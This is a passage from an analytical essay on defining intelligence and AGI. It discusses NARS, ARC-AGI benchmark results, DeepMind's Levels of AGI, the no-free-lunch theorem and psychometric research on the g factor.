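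Wang distinguishes intelligence from fixed abilities, such as an animal's instincts or an ordinary computer program, even those that solve their problems perfectly. Wang grants that instinct is often simpler and more efficient in a stable environment. For example, if the left lever nearly always pays more, always pulling it is simpler and more efficient than learning which lever to pull. If the environment is completely unpredictable, neither instinct nor intelligence helps. Intelligence works better than instinct only when the environment changes, but slowly enough for past experience to remain useful.

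This definition differs from Chollet's in two ways. Wang includes limits on computing time, which Chollet mentions as a possible addition but leaves out of the main formula. AIXI needs infinite computation, so it does not meet Wang's definition. Wang also judges the attempt to adapt, whereas under Chollet's formula a system scores only if its training produces enough skill. If past experience supported a change in behaviour, Wang counts the change as adaptive even when it makes things worse, so saying yes to the stranger's thirteenth note was still intelligent by his standard.

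Wang has built a program based on the definition, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS). It applies deduction, induction, abduction and several other kinds of inference to statements in a single format, and each statement has a "truth-value" that measures how well the evidence supports it. Suppose NARS has recorded 40 rainy nights that left the streets wet, and then records one that left them dry. A rule called revision combines the new case with the old ones, and the support for "rain leaves the streets wet" drops from 40 out of 40 to 40 out of 41. This step is both an inference from evidence and the way NARS learns. Wang describes learning, planning and categorising as different aspects of the same reasoning process.

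In NARS, learning is a kind of inference, so the two need not be separate abilities. They may still be separate in people or in neural networks.

### Is learning a kind of inference?

Erik Larson's 2021 book, *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, dealt almost entirely with inference, but he revised this view in *The Fiction of Generalizable AI* (Mind Matters, 2025): "Intelligence isn't just inference; it is inference plus learning." Larson draws on Chollet's reading of Legg and Hutter, which holds that an agent that has to succeed in a wide range of environments will face tasks nobody prepared it for, so it can't rely only on the skills it already has.

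However, Larson describes inference as deciding how to update our beliefs, given what we already know and what we observe. Updating beliefs in response to observations is a form of learning, and NARS does this in the dry street example. So learning adds something to inference only if it involves more than updating beliefs in this way.

Learning does seem to involve more than inference, because a learner also has to remember. After brain surgery in 1953, an American patient named Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of facts or events. He could still reason and did well on intelligence tests, but he soon forgot his conclusions. Yet over several days he got better at tracing a star he could see only in a mirror, with no memory of having tried it before. He had learned a skill without remembering anything he might have inferred it from.

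A defender of the identity claim could reply that Molaison's brain was estimating the correct hand movements from earlier errors, which is inference in the statistician's sense. Even if so, his brain also had to store those estimates, which is different from making them. A learner may also have to seek out evidence. Reasoning may suggest that an untried lever is worth pulling, but the learner has to pull it to find out what reward it gives.

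On this account, learning involves getting examples, working out a rule from them, and remembering the rule, but only working out the rule is inductive inference. The tests developed from Chollet's paper let us examine these parts of learning somewhat separately.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet's paper included a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. For example, a diagonal line may continue across the grid and bounce off a red obstacle, or the output may be whichever shape appears most often. The test-taker then gets a new input grid and has to produce the whole output grid without error. Every puzzle has a different rule, and some puzzles are secret, so developers can't program the answers in advance. The puzzles require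 no language, only knowledge that some psychologists think people are born with, such as object persistence, counting small numbers, and basic geometry.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format, but many of its puzzles combine several rules or use a rule that depends on context. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that people taking the test alone averaged 60 per cent, while panels solved every puzzle. The winner of the 2025 competition, which limited the hardware programs could use, scored 24.03 per cent. The 2026 winner scored 91.25 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

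Commercial models, which don't have to meet the competition's limits, improved too. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 scored 37.6 per cent in 2025 at $2.20 a puzzle, and by February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6 per cent at $13.62. On ARC-AGI-1, the cost of a high score fell from $4,500 a puzzle for OpenAI's o3 to about $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro a year later. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of this saving to running fewer attempts in parallel. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, plots scores against cost on its *Leaderboard* because it considers efficiency part of intelligence.

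Each puzzle in these two tests supplies all the evidence, so the main task is to infer the rule. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger show that a program can solve some of these puzzles by inference alone. Their system, AlexNot, has no neural network and searches for programs that best compress the example grids. It solves 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

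ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of simple games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the player sees only a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a set of permitted actions. The player has to discover what the actions do and how to win. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number that people needed when they first played it. A system scores 100 per cent if it finishes every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

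The standard test setup lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Another setup, called a provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports GPT-6 Astra's results with both setups. The other figures below come from Zeng and colleagues and from Faisal.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
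|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.78% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% ($26,098) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on the ARC-AGI-3 games puzzled OpenAI because the model had already solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to memory. The model's scores tripled when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning and condense its history.

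The software around the model explains only part of GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score, although Constantin (2026) attributes the score to it in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score would be below 50 per cent even if tripled, while Astra reached 99.9 per cent with much the same help. But the setup clearly matters, since Astra's score differed by 37 points between two tests with the same weights. Memory is therefore an important part of learning that is not itself inference, though a model that forgets its evidence will also infer less well from it.

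Inference can also make learning more efficient. With the standard setup and medium reasoning effort, Astra scored 38.6 per cent and cost $48,090. With maximum effort, it scored 62.7 per cent and cost $26,098. The total cost fell despite the extra reasoning because the model needed fewer actions to solve the games. The same model learned from less experience when it reasoned more, which is some of the best evidence for the core claim.

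Explicit hypothesis testing also works well in these games. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tests guesses about a game's rules a few actions at a time. It keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the guesses it has ruled out. The agent scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard without training its weights on the test games, using a single graphics card for nine hours.

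Chollet's argument that skill can come from training data or built-in knowledge rather than intelligence also applies to these scores. ARC Prize counts actions and dollars, but not what a model learned before the test. Vahdati and colleagues report that the 2025 competition winners needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. Zeng and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 13.33 to 95.35 per cent with software called Schema, which has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything seen so far, and use it to plan. The people who designed this method supplied some of the intelligence, much like the engineer who solved the IQ puzzle.

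By contrast, Vakde (2026), in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network from scratch for an hour and a half on only the ARC puzzles. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 93 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, but it had also learned from an enormous amount of text. The small network may be more intelligent by Chollet's formula, although the two differ too much in skill for a fair comparison.

ARC may also measure only one class of puzzle. All its tasks use small coloured grids, so a system could learn them efficiently and still be slow to learn a language or a trade. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) calls success on ARC impressive but no proof of AGI, and he expects the model to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. Chollet writes in his own guidelines that a good test should come with evidence of how well it predicts success on real tasks.

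The ARC Prize organisers argue that these games require the same abilities from models as recent mathematical proofs: finding goals, planning, memory and exploration. GPT-5.6 Sol complicates this argument, because it could solve an open mathematical problem but, at least under the standard setup, failed at games that ordinary people can learn. The organisers are preparing a fourth test for early 2027, which will require systems to create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

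### Final skill and speed of learning

ARC-AGI-3 measures how efficiently a system learns a new game, but not whether it keeps improving over many games. *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) tested for such improvement in chess and small-board versions of Go and Hex. The models' weights stayed fixed. The models began each game with no memory of earlier conversations, but they could use a folder of programs, strategies and notes they had written after previous games.

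The harder version of the chess test had 20 rounds. In each round, the model played 16 training games, studied the records and revised its folder. It also played 12 separate test games against opponents of similar strength, but could not study those. Singh and colleagues define plasticity as the gain in the test score per $1,000 spent on learning. To calculate it, they fit a curve to the scores and measure the gain up to the point where the curve has completed 90 per cent of its rise.

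| Model | Hard chess, first score | Hard chess, average of last five scores | Plasticity across the three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 37.5 | 73.3 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 25.0 | 66.4 | 233 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 0 | 36.9 | 298 |

Fable 5 reached the highest level across the three games, but Sol gained about five times as much per dollar. The most skilled model was not the most efficient learner, which is consistent with Chollet's argument. Plasticity differs from Chollet's measure, though, because it depends on the prices companies charge and doesn't account for how much each model already knew about chess. A model that starts with a high score also has less room to improve.

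The models' mistakes suggest that learning requires using conclusions as well as reaching and storing them. When GPT-5.6 Luna's folder held something relevant to a chess move, the model failed to use it about 98 per cent of the time, and it showed no reliable improvement. In one run, GPT-5.5 repeatedly wrote itself an instruction to load its saved move-picking program right away, but still began each game by listing and reading files.

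Fable 5 did much better. In one run it wrote its own chess engine, a program that looks ahead to choose moves, and improved it after specific mistakes. For example, when it lost track of a threat to its king, it added a search for moves that get the king out of check. But using the folder didn't guarantee success. Four models used theirs at 94 to 98 per cent of relevant moves, yet their scores differed widely.

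These results also raise a problem for any definition that treats learning efficiency as a single number, because a system's rate of learning varies between tasks. When the same researchers tested agents on NetHack, a long and complicated dungeon game, Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420, while Claude Opus 5.5's rose from about 2,000 to 6,000. Singh and colleagues conclude that plasticity is a property of an agent under a particular learning procedure, not a fixed property of the model.

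The rate also changes during a single task. Suppose one learner gains 30 points from the first $100 of practice and nothing after that, while another gains 10 points from every $100. After $100, the first learner has been three times as efficient. After $300 they are equal, and after $600 the second has been twice as efficient. Chollet's formula avoids the need to choose a stopping point by fixing the skill level both learners must reach, but the ranking then depends on that level. The first learner is more efficient at reaching 30 points but never reaches 40.

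## Intelligence as human-level performance across tasks

Several of the best-known definitions of AGI compare what a system can do with what people can do, without requiring any inner ability such as reasoning or learning. An employer thinking of replacing a team of translators with an AI system would judge it in a similar way, caring much more about how well it translates than about how efficiently it learned to. Legg and Hutter's measure also depends only on an agent's results, but it covers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives people no special place. Performance definitions are mostly limited to tasks that people do, and they require performance at or above the human level.

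### What OpenAI and DeepMind mean by AGI

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has not always kept to these words. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* has a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". When the chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the company's mission in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), he left AGI undefined. He had already told an interviewer in 2024 that he no longer thought of it as "like a moment in time", according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*

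Whether a system meets the charter's definition can depend on how "most" is measured. Suppose desk jobs take up 40 per cent of working hours but earn 55 per cent of wages, and physical jobs account for the rest. A system that outperformed people at all desk work and no physical work would outperform them at most work by wages but not by hours. The list of valuable work also changes. People once earned a living by calculating logarithm tables, but nobody pays for that now, so a machine that takes over a job may also remove it from the list.

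*Position*, a 2023 paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein, Shane Legg and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes a scale called Levels of AGI instead of a single threshold. The scale has two dimensions. Performance, or depth, is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality, or breadth, is the range of tasks on which it reaches that level.

| Level | Minimum performance on most tasks in the range | Narrow example | General example |
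|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | People doing small online jobs through Amazon Mechanical Turk |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
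| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet |

A revision in September 2025 renamed level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but kept the ratings from September 2023, so the right-hand column describes the models of that time. Morris and colleagues think "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people had meant by AGI, while OpenAI's charter fits "Exceptional AGI" better. A system could therefore be AGI in the usual sense two levels before it met OpenAI's definition.

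Laboratories have practical reasons to define AGI this way. Morris and colleagues argue that what a machine can do is much easier to measure than whether it thinks, and matters more for its effects on the world. Researchers have no agreed test for consciousness, and neural networks have succeeded without learning the way people do. A definition that required consciousness or a humanlike brain could therefore exclude systems that change society.

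Money can also depend on how AGI is defined. Aguilera Briones traces the case of Microsoft, OpenAI's main early investor. Under the partnership's 2019 terms, OpenAI itself would reportedly decide whether it had built AGI. In October 2025 the companies announced that Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration. Six months later they made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones, without explaining why. A company's financial stake is a good reason to want someone else to judge whether it has built AGI, though it doesn't make the company's definition wrong.

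### Which people, which tasks, what conditions

Whether a system performs at "human level" depends on which people it is compared with. The Levels of AGI scale uses only adults who have the relevant skill, so it would compare a system's written English with that of people fluent in English. DeepMind's follow-up, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), uses a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The choice of comparison group can make a large difference. Suppose 5 per cent of adults can translate from Portuguese, and a system does it better than 60 per cent of them. On the Levels scale, the system is Competent. Measured against all adults, it beats the 95 per cent who can't translate from Portuguese and another 3 per cent who can, which puts it at the 98th percentile, almost Exceptional.

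The choice of tasks is harder still. Morris and colleagues require a wide range of non-physical tasks, including knowing when to ask for help and learning new skills, the ability Chollet put at the centre. They don't list the tasks, but they expect that a system would have to pass a very high percentage of them, probably below 100, and that testers would keep adding new ones. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scale has five grades of performance above "No AI" but treats generality as all or nothing. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they propose five grades of generality as well. Grading generality seems right, since a system that can do half of what people do is neither narrow nor general.

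Burnell and colleagues draw on psychology to list ten faculties: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions (such as planning), problem solving, and social cognition. Each system gets a percentile for each faculty instead of one overall grade. They think a system that falls below the median person on even one faculty is likely to struggle with some real-world tasks.

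Results also depend on test conditions. Morris and colleagues judged that the image generator DALL-E 2 could produce Expert-level pictures but might be only Competent in practice, because most users struggled to write good prompts. Burnell and colleagues want people and machines to have the same instructions and tools. They would test a whole system, including its built-in tools, but admit that this is a bit like concluding that people become more intelligent when given a calculator. If the system can search the internet, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of searching. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 shows how much can depend on test conditions.

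### Has AGI arrived?

Claims that AGI already exists date back to at least 2023, when Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models qualified because they could discuss almost any topic and attempt a huge variety of tasks. Morris and colleagues replied that breadth isn't enough if the answers are unreliable.

A strong version of the claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. In June 2026, Aguilera Briones tested this version against several families of definitions.

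| Family | What it counts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Results on a set of tasks | AGI, if the tasks are broad enough |
| Economic, such as OpenAI's charter | Work taken over from people | Undecided without evidence about jobs |
| Graded scale, such as Levels of AGI | Depth and breadth | "Emerging" only |
| Psychometric, such as the test battery of Hendrycks and colleagues | A full profile of human abilities | Not AGI, mainly because of poor long-term memory |
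| Skill acquisition, such as Chollet's measure | Efficient learning of new tasks | Not AGI |

Only the performance family could certify the claim. A sixth position, that no shared definition is possible or even desirable, gives no verdict.

The performance and psychometric families can both use a well-educated adult as their standard and still give different verdicts. Suppose a system beats such an adult on 90 of 100 tasks but remembers nothing from one day to the next. It passes a performance test that requires beating the adult on many tasks, but fails a psychometric test that requires matching the adult in every area. Aguilera Briones suggests that the claim sounds convincing because it uses the educated adult as a standard without applying the stricter test. Aguilera Briones wrote the claim, chose the definitions and scored them alone, so other people might reach different verdicts.

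The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and some of it is now outdated. The verdict on skill acquisition was based on the 2025 competition results for ARC-AGI-2, which the 2026 winner far surpassed. DeepMind gave its "Emerging" rating to models that were weak at mathematics and often wrong about facts, but models have since solved open mathematical problems. Without a list of cognitive tasks, it is hard to say whether models are now Competent at *most* of them. The objection about memory has held up better, since developers still normally leave a model's weights fixed after training.

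Aguilera Briones argues that more capable systems won't settle the dispute by themselves, because the definitions use different criteria. This is true as long as systems are strong in some abilities and weak in others. But if one system took over most jobs, learned new tasks as efficiently as people and remembered what it learned, it would satisfy every family of definitions in the table, and the choice between them would matter much less.

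The argument has continued through 2026. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, as Fortune (2026) reported from Davos. "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", a *Nature* article by Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues, took the opposite view. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, replied that command of language is not enough. They cited Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test of whether a machine could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. Failing this test wouldn't disqualify a system on DeepMind's scale, though, because the scale doesn't require physical skills.

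Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini program, takes a middle position. According to the news site The Decoder, he would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years ago, but he thinks they still can't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. His objection about learning from experience is the stronger one, since solving long-open mathematical problems arguably counts as a breakthrough.

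### Is anyone generally intelligent?

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who long led AI research at Meta, argues that nothing has general intelligence, including people. He says evolution gave humans the abilities that helped them survive, and they can't see which abilities they lack. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he points out that a $30 gadget can beat almost anyone at chess. He objects to the word "general", but has no doubt that machines will eventually match people in every domain.

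After LeCun made this argument on a podcast in December 2025, Hassabis replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). Universal intelligence, in Legg and Hutter's sense, means succeeding across all computable environments. Hassabis considers a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He believes brains and large AI models come close to this. As for chess, he finds it amazing that people could invent the game at all with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

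Chess is a weak example for LeCun because the dispute is about breadth. Losing to a machine shows that people have limited depth at chess, but the same person can also learn cooking and contract law. Hassabis's criterion, if taken strictly, excludes anything a computer can run, because every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. If he means only that a brain could carry out any computation, given instructions and unlimited time, then a laptop with enough memory is general too. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, make a related reply that even if brains can in theory compute anything, real people have too little time, memory and attention to handle more than a tiny fraction of the possible problems.

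### The no-free-lunch theorem

LeCun also argues from the no-free-lunch theorem, a mathematical result, that "There can never be a completely general intelligence". Hassabis accepts the theorem and grants that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of thing it learns.

Suppose a shop was open on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, and two learners have to predict whether it will open on Thursday and Friday. There are four possible outcomes. One learner predicts that the shop will open on both days, and the other predicts that it will open on neither.

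| What happens on Thursday and Friday | Days right: "as before" | Days right: "the opposite" |
|---|---|---|
| Open, open | 2 | 0 |
| Open, closed | 1 | 1 |
| Closed, open | 1 | 1 |
| Closed, closed | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If all four possibilities are equally likely, both learners do exactly as well as someone tossing a coin. The same reasoning applies to n questions with k possible answers each. If the learner has seen the answers to m of them, k^(n−m) complete sets of answers fit what it has seen, and k^(n−m−1) of those give any particular answer to a new question. Every guess is therefore right in 1/k of the cases, regardless of how the learner chose it.

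Experience with other problems doesn't help, because the same counting applies to them. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* illustrates this with an imaginary story about evolution. An endless variety of creatures is born, each with a random, fixed response to every possible challenge. On each of the first three days, a challenge kills every creature with the wrong response. On the fourth day a new challenge arrives, and the survivors do no better than chance, because their responses to the earlier challenges are unrelated to their responses to this one.

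The theorem matters for AI only if all possibilities are equally likely, and they aren't. A shop that has opened three days running, for example, usually opens on the fourth. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, show how unusual real data are. If a file is generated by coin tosses, the chance that any program can describe it in at least ten fewer bits is at most 1 in 512, yet real datasets compress a great deal. They also took neural networks designed for images and trained them on tables of data about things like airline delays, and the networks still favored the correct labels over random ones. Different subjects seem to share enough structure for one learner that favors simple patterns to do well in many of them.

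The theorem also gives no advantage to specialists. If every pattern were equally likely, a program designed only to predict shop openings would be right about half the days on average, like any other program. So the theorem can't show that a narrow system is possible and a broad one isn't. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* points out that if the equal-likelihood assumption held, learning in general would be futile, which experience contradicts.

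LeCun is still right that no learner can be good at all conceivable problems, because every successful learner has to favour some patterns over others before it sees any data. Solomonoff induction, for example, favours patterns that a short program can produce. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves that with such a preference, some learning methods beat the rest and do well on all structured problems, though no computer can fully carry them out. But *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) finds only a limited advantage when the task is to search for the best option.

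The remaining dispute is mostly about what "general" means. LeCun is right if it means good at every conceivable problem, but the theorem is no obstacle if it means good at a very wide range of the problems that actually exist in the world. Experiments are needed to find out how much performance a system has to give up to gain that breadth.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues expect the loss to be large, and would replace AGI with a different goal. They argue that a useful definition has to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess, and that the well-known ones all fail. Legg and Hutter's isn't feasible, because no finite system can do well in every computable environment. Definitions that base generality on human abilities are inconsistent, because humans are specialised. OpenAI's is impossible to assess, because testers would have to check an ever-growing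 list of jobs.

Their alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. It is measured by how quickly a system learns new skills. This is close to Chollet's definition, except that they reject the label "general" and the use of humans as the benchmark. They expect many specialised systems, such as one for predicting protein structures and another for folding laundry, instead of one that does everything.

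Goldfeder and colleagues' main argument for specialisation is that a system with finite energy has less to spend on each task as the number of tasks grows. This would be decisive if tasks had nothing in common, but the researchers concede that training on several tasks can help when the tasks share structure and hurts when they compete. AlphaFold, which specialises in predicting protein structures, supports their case. General-purpose language models count against it, since they can now solve open problems in mathematics as well as learn unfamiliar games.

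The proposal also keeps some of the difficulties it was meant to remove. Goldfeder and colleagues leave "useful" undefined, so someone still has to choose the tasks. "Any task humans can do" is at least as broad as most definitions of AGI, and a system that could adapt to all those tasks would be general in the sense most people mean. The main change is that the proposal judges a system by what it can learn rather than what it can already do.

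### Inference as a means

LeCun thinks that intelligence is mainly about predicting the consequences of actions and using the predictions to plan, which is close to the core claim. By a pure performance definition, however, intelligence is not the same as inference ability, because a superb reasoner that forgets its instructions or can't finish a long job will fail many tasks. The definition doesn't require reasoning either. Morris and colleagues state that an AGI need not think or understand in a humanlike way, so a system that got the right results without drawing any conclusions would qualify. Under such a definition, inference matters only because it helps a system complete tasks.

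Inference may be a necessary means to human-level performance. No one can store the answer to a problem that no one has thought of yet, so a system has to work out more for itself as testers add new tasks. How much inference a performance definition requires therefore depends largely on the choice of tasks, which its supporters have left open.

Burnell and colleagues list reasoning as a faculty and define it as the ability to draw valid conclusions. They say automatic pattern matching wouldn't normally count. But they assess only what a system accomplishes, not how, so a pattern matcher that gave the right answers would receive a full score for reasoning. Their profiles could still be used to test whether intelligence is the same as inference ability. If systems that score higher on reasoning also tend to score higher on the other nine faculties, inference may explain much of their performance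 on those faculties, but if the scores vary independently, it probably doesn't.

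## Whether reasoning is the core of a single general ability

If inference ability largely explains the rest of intelligence, people who reason well should also do well on most other mental tests. Psychologists have studied this for more than a century and found that they usually do. This is the strongest evidence that reasoning is the core of general ability, but it doesn't show whether reasoning causes this pattern or whether the pattern also holds for machines.

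### Spearman's general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people's scores on very different mental tests correlate positively. Someone with a large vocabulary, for example, is more likely than average to be good at arithmetic. A correlation of 1 means scores on two tests rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means they have no tendency to rise or fall together. Here are some invented correlations between four tests.

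| | Reasoning | Vocabulary | Spatial | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| Vocabulary | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Spatial | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.35 |
| Speed | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1 |

Spearman proposed that each test score depends on one general factor, g, and on something specific to that test. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If two tests have nothing in common except g, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, so we can calculate the loadings from the correlations in the table. For reasoning, we multiply its correlations with vocabulary and spatial ability and divide by the correlation between those two: 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. The vocabulary and spatial loadings cancel out, so 0.81 is the square of reasoning's loading. The loading is therefore 0.9. The same method gives 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for spatial ability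 and 0.5 for speed.

We can check this by replacing spatial ability with speed, which gives 0.72 × 0.45 / 0.40 = 0.81 again. If one factor explains the whole table, all such calculations must agree, but with real data they agree only roughly. For instance, two vocabulary tests usually correlate more strongly than their loadings on g predict, so researchers add further factors.

The square of a test's loading is the share of the variation in its scores that g accounts for. The average over these four tests is 55 per cent. Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted total of the scores that captures the most variation. This total, called the first component, accounts for about 65 per cent of the variation in this table. The figure is higher because the total also includes some variation specific to single tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer,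 2026) reports that the first component typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent in real tests of people.

Spearman also had a theory of the mental work behind g. As Kvist and Gustafsson (2007) explain in *The relation between fluid intelligence and the general factor*, he thought it involved apprehending experience, "eduction of relations" and "eduction of correlates". To educe is to draw out. To answer "Glove is to hand as sock is to what?", you first draw out the relation between a glove and a hand, which is that one covers the other. You then apply that relation to the sock to get the correlate, a foot. Both steps are inferences. Spearman's theory led to Raven's Progressive Matrices, a test in which people work out which piece completes a pattern, as in the ARC puzzles. Many psychologists regard Raven's test as the model test of g.

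### Fluid reasoning and g

Most psychologists now arrange mental abilities in a hierarchy, with dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom and about ten broad ones above them. Those who accept g place it at the top. The best-known version is the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Two of its broad abilities are fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems by induction, deduction and similar operations, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and verbal skill gained through education and experience.

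In 1984 the Swedish psychologist Jan-Eric Gustafsson argued that fluid intelligence and g are the same thing. He used confirmatory factor analysis, in which researchers specify in advance which tests depend on which factors and then check how well that model fits the correlations between the tests. Fluid intelligence had a loading of 1 on g, and several later studies found the same. *Hierarchical models of ability at individual and class levels* (Härnqvist, Gustafsson and colleagues, 1994), a study of 1,274 Swedish pupils in grades 4 to 6 and 1,310 in grades 7 to 9, also found that the general factor was most closely related to fluid abilities.

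The psychologist Raymond Cattell had already suggested why this might be so. According to his investment theory, children start with a single general ability to perceive relations and "invest" it in learning skills such as reading and calculating. People learn most new words by inferring their meaning from context, so a vocabulary test partly measures how well someone reasoned in the past. If this is right, inference explains much of what looks like mere knowledge, as the core claim requires.

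Kvist and Gustafsson tested this theory on about 3,570 adults whom Swedish employment offices had assessed for vocational training. The 17 tests included Raven's matrices, number series, antonyms, spatial puzzles and crossing out matching symbols at speed, although nobody took all of them. The theory predicts that fluid intelligence and g will be almost identical among people who have had similar chances to learn, but less similar in a mixed group, where some people know few Swedish words because they arrived recently.

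| Group | Number of people | Relationship between fluid intelligence and g |
|---|---|---|
| Schooled in Sweden | 2,358 | close to 1 |
| European immigrants | 620 | close to 1 |
| Non-European immigrants | 591 | close to 1 |
| All together | about 3,570 | 0.83 |

The lower figure for the mixed group is only weak evidence for the investment theory, because recent arrivals would score lower on Swedish vocabulary regardless of why the other scores correlate. The near-perfect relationship within each group is stronger evidence, because the theory could easily have been wrong about it.

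John Carroll, of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, reanalysed Gustafsson's 1984 data with a different method and did not find a perfect relationship between fluid intelligence and g, though fluid intelligence still had the highest loading of any broad ability. John Horn rejected g, arguing that it is a blend whose make-up depends on which tests the researcher includes. One analysis supports this: vocabulary and similar tests had the highest loadings when several were included, but not when there was only one. However, g scores from different large sets of tests correlate almost perfectly. Kvist and Gustafsson themselves call the support for equating fluid intelligence with g strong but not unanimous.

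Even if reasoning had a loading of 1 on g, not every mental ability would be a form of reasoning. In the invented table, g leaves 36 per cent of the variation in vocabulary and 75 per cent of the variation in speed unexplained. If g is reasoning, reasoning explains only the variation that the tests share, and something else explains the remaining variation in each test.

### Correlations without a single ability

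Psychologists have proposed several ways the scores could correlate without a single underlying ability. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed the oldest in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 independent processes and each test draws on 60 of them, chosen at random. Any two tests will share about 36, and if each process matters equally, their scores will correlate at about 36/60 = 0.6. Factor analysis of many such tests would find a strong g, even though the processes are unrelated.

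Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016, is a more specific version of this idea. It holds that tests of all kinds use some of the same processes for controlling attention and keeping information in mind, plus others specific to one kind of test. Reasoning tests rely most on the shared processes, so fluid intelligence is almost the same as g.

In mutualism, a 2006 theory by Han van der Maas and colleagues, abilities start out separate but help each other grow. A larger vocabulary helps a child follow a mathematics lesson, and better reasoning helps the child guess what new words mean. After some years, children who are ahead in one ability tend to be ahead in the others.

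Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, a real ability that makes the scores correlate. All these theories accept psychometric g, at least in a limited form, but deny that psychological g exists. On this view, g is like a price index, which rises when most prices rise but doesn't cause them to rise.

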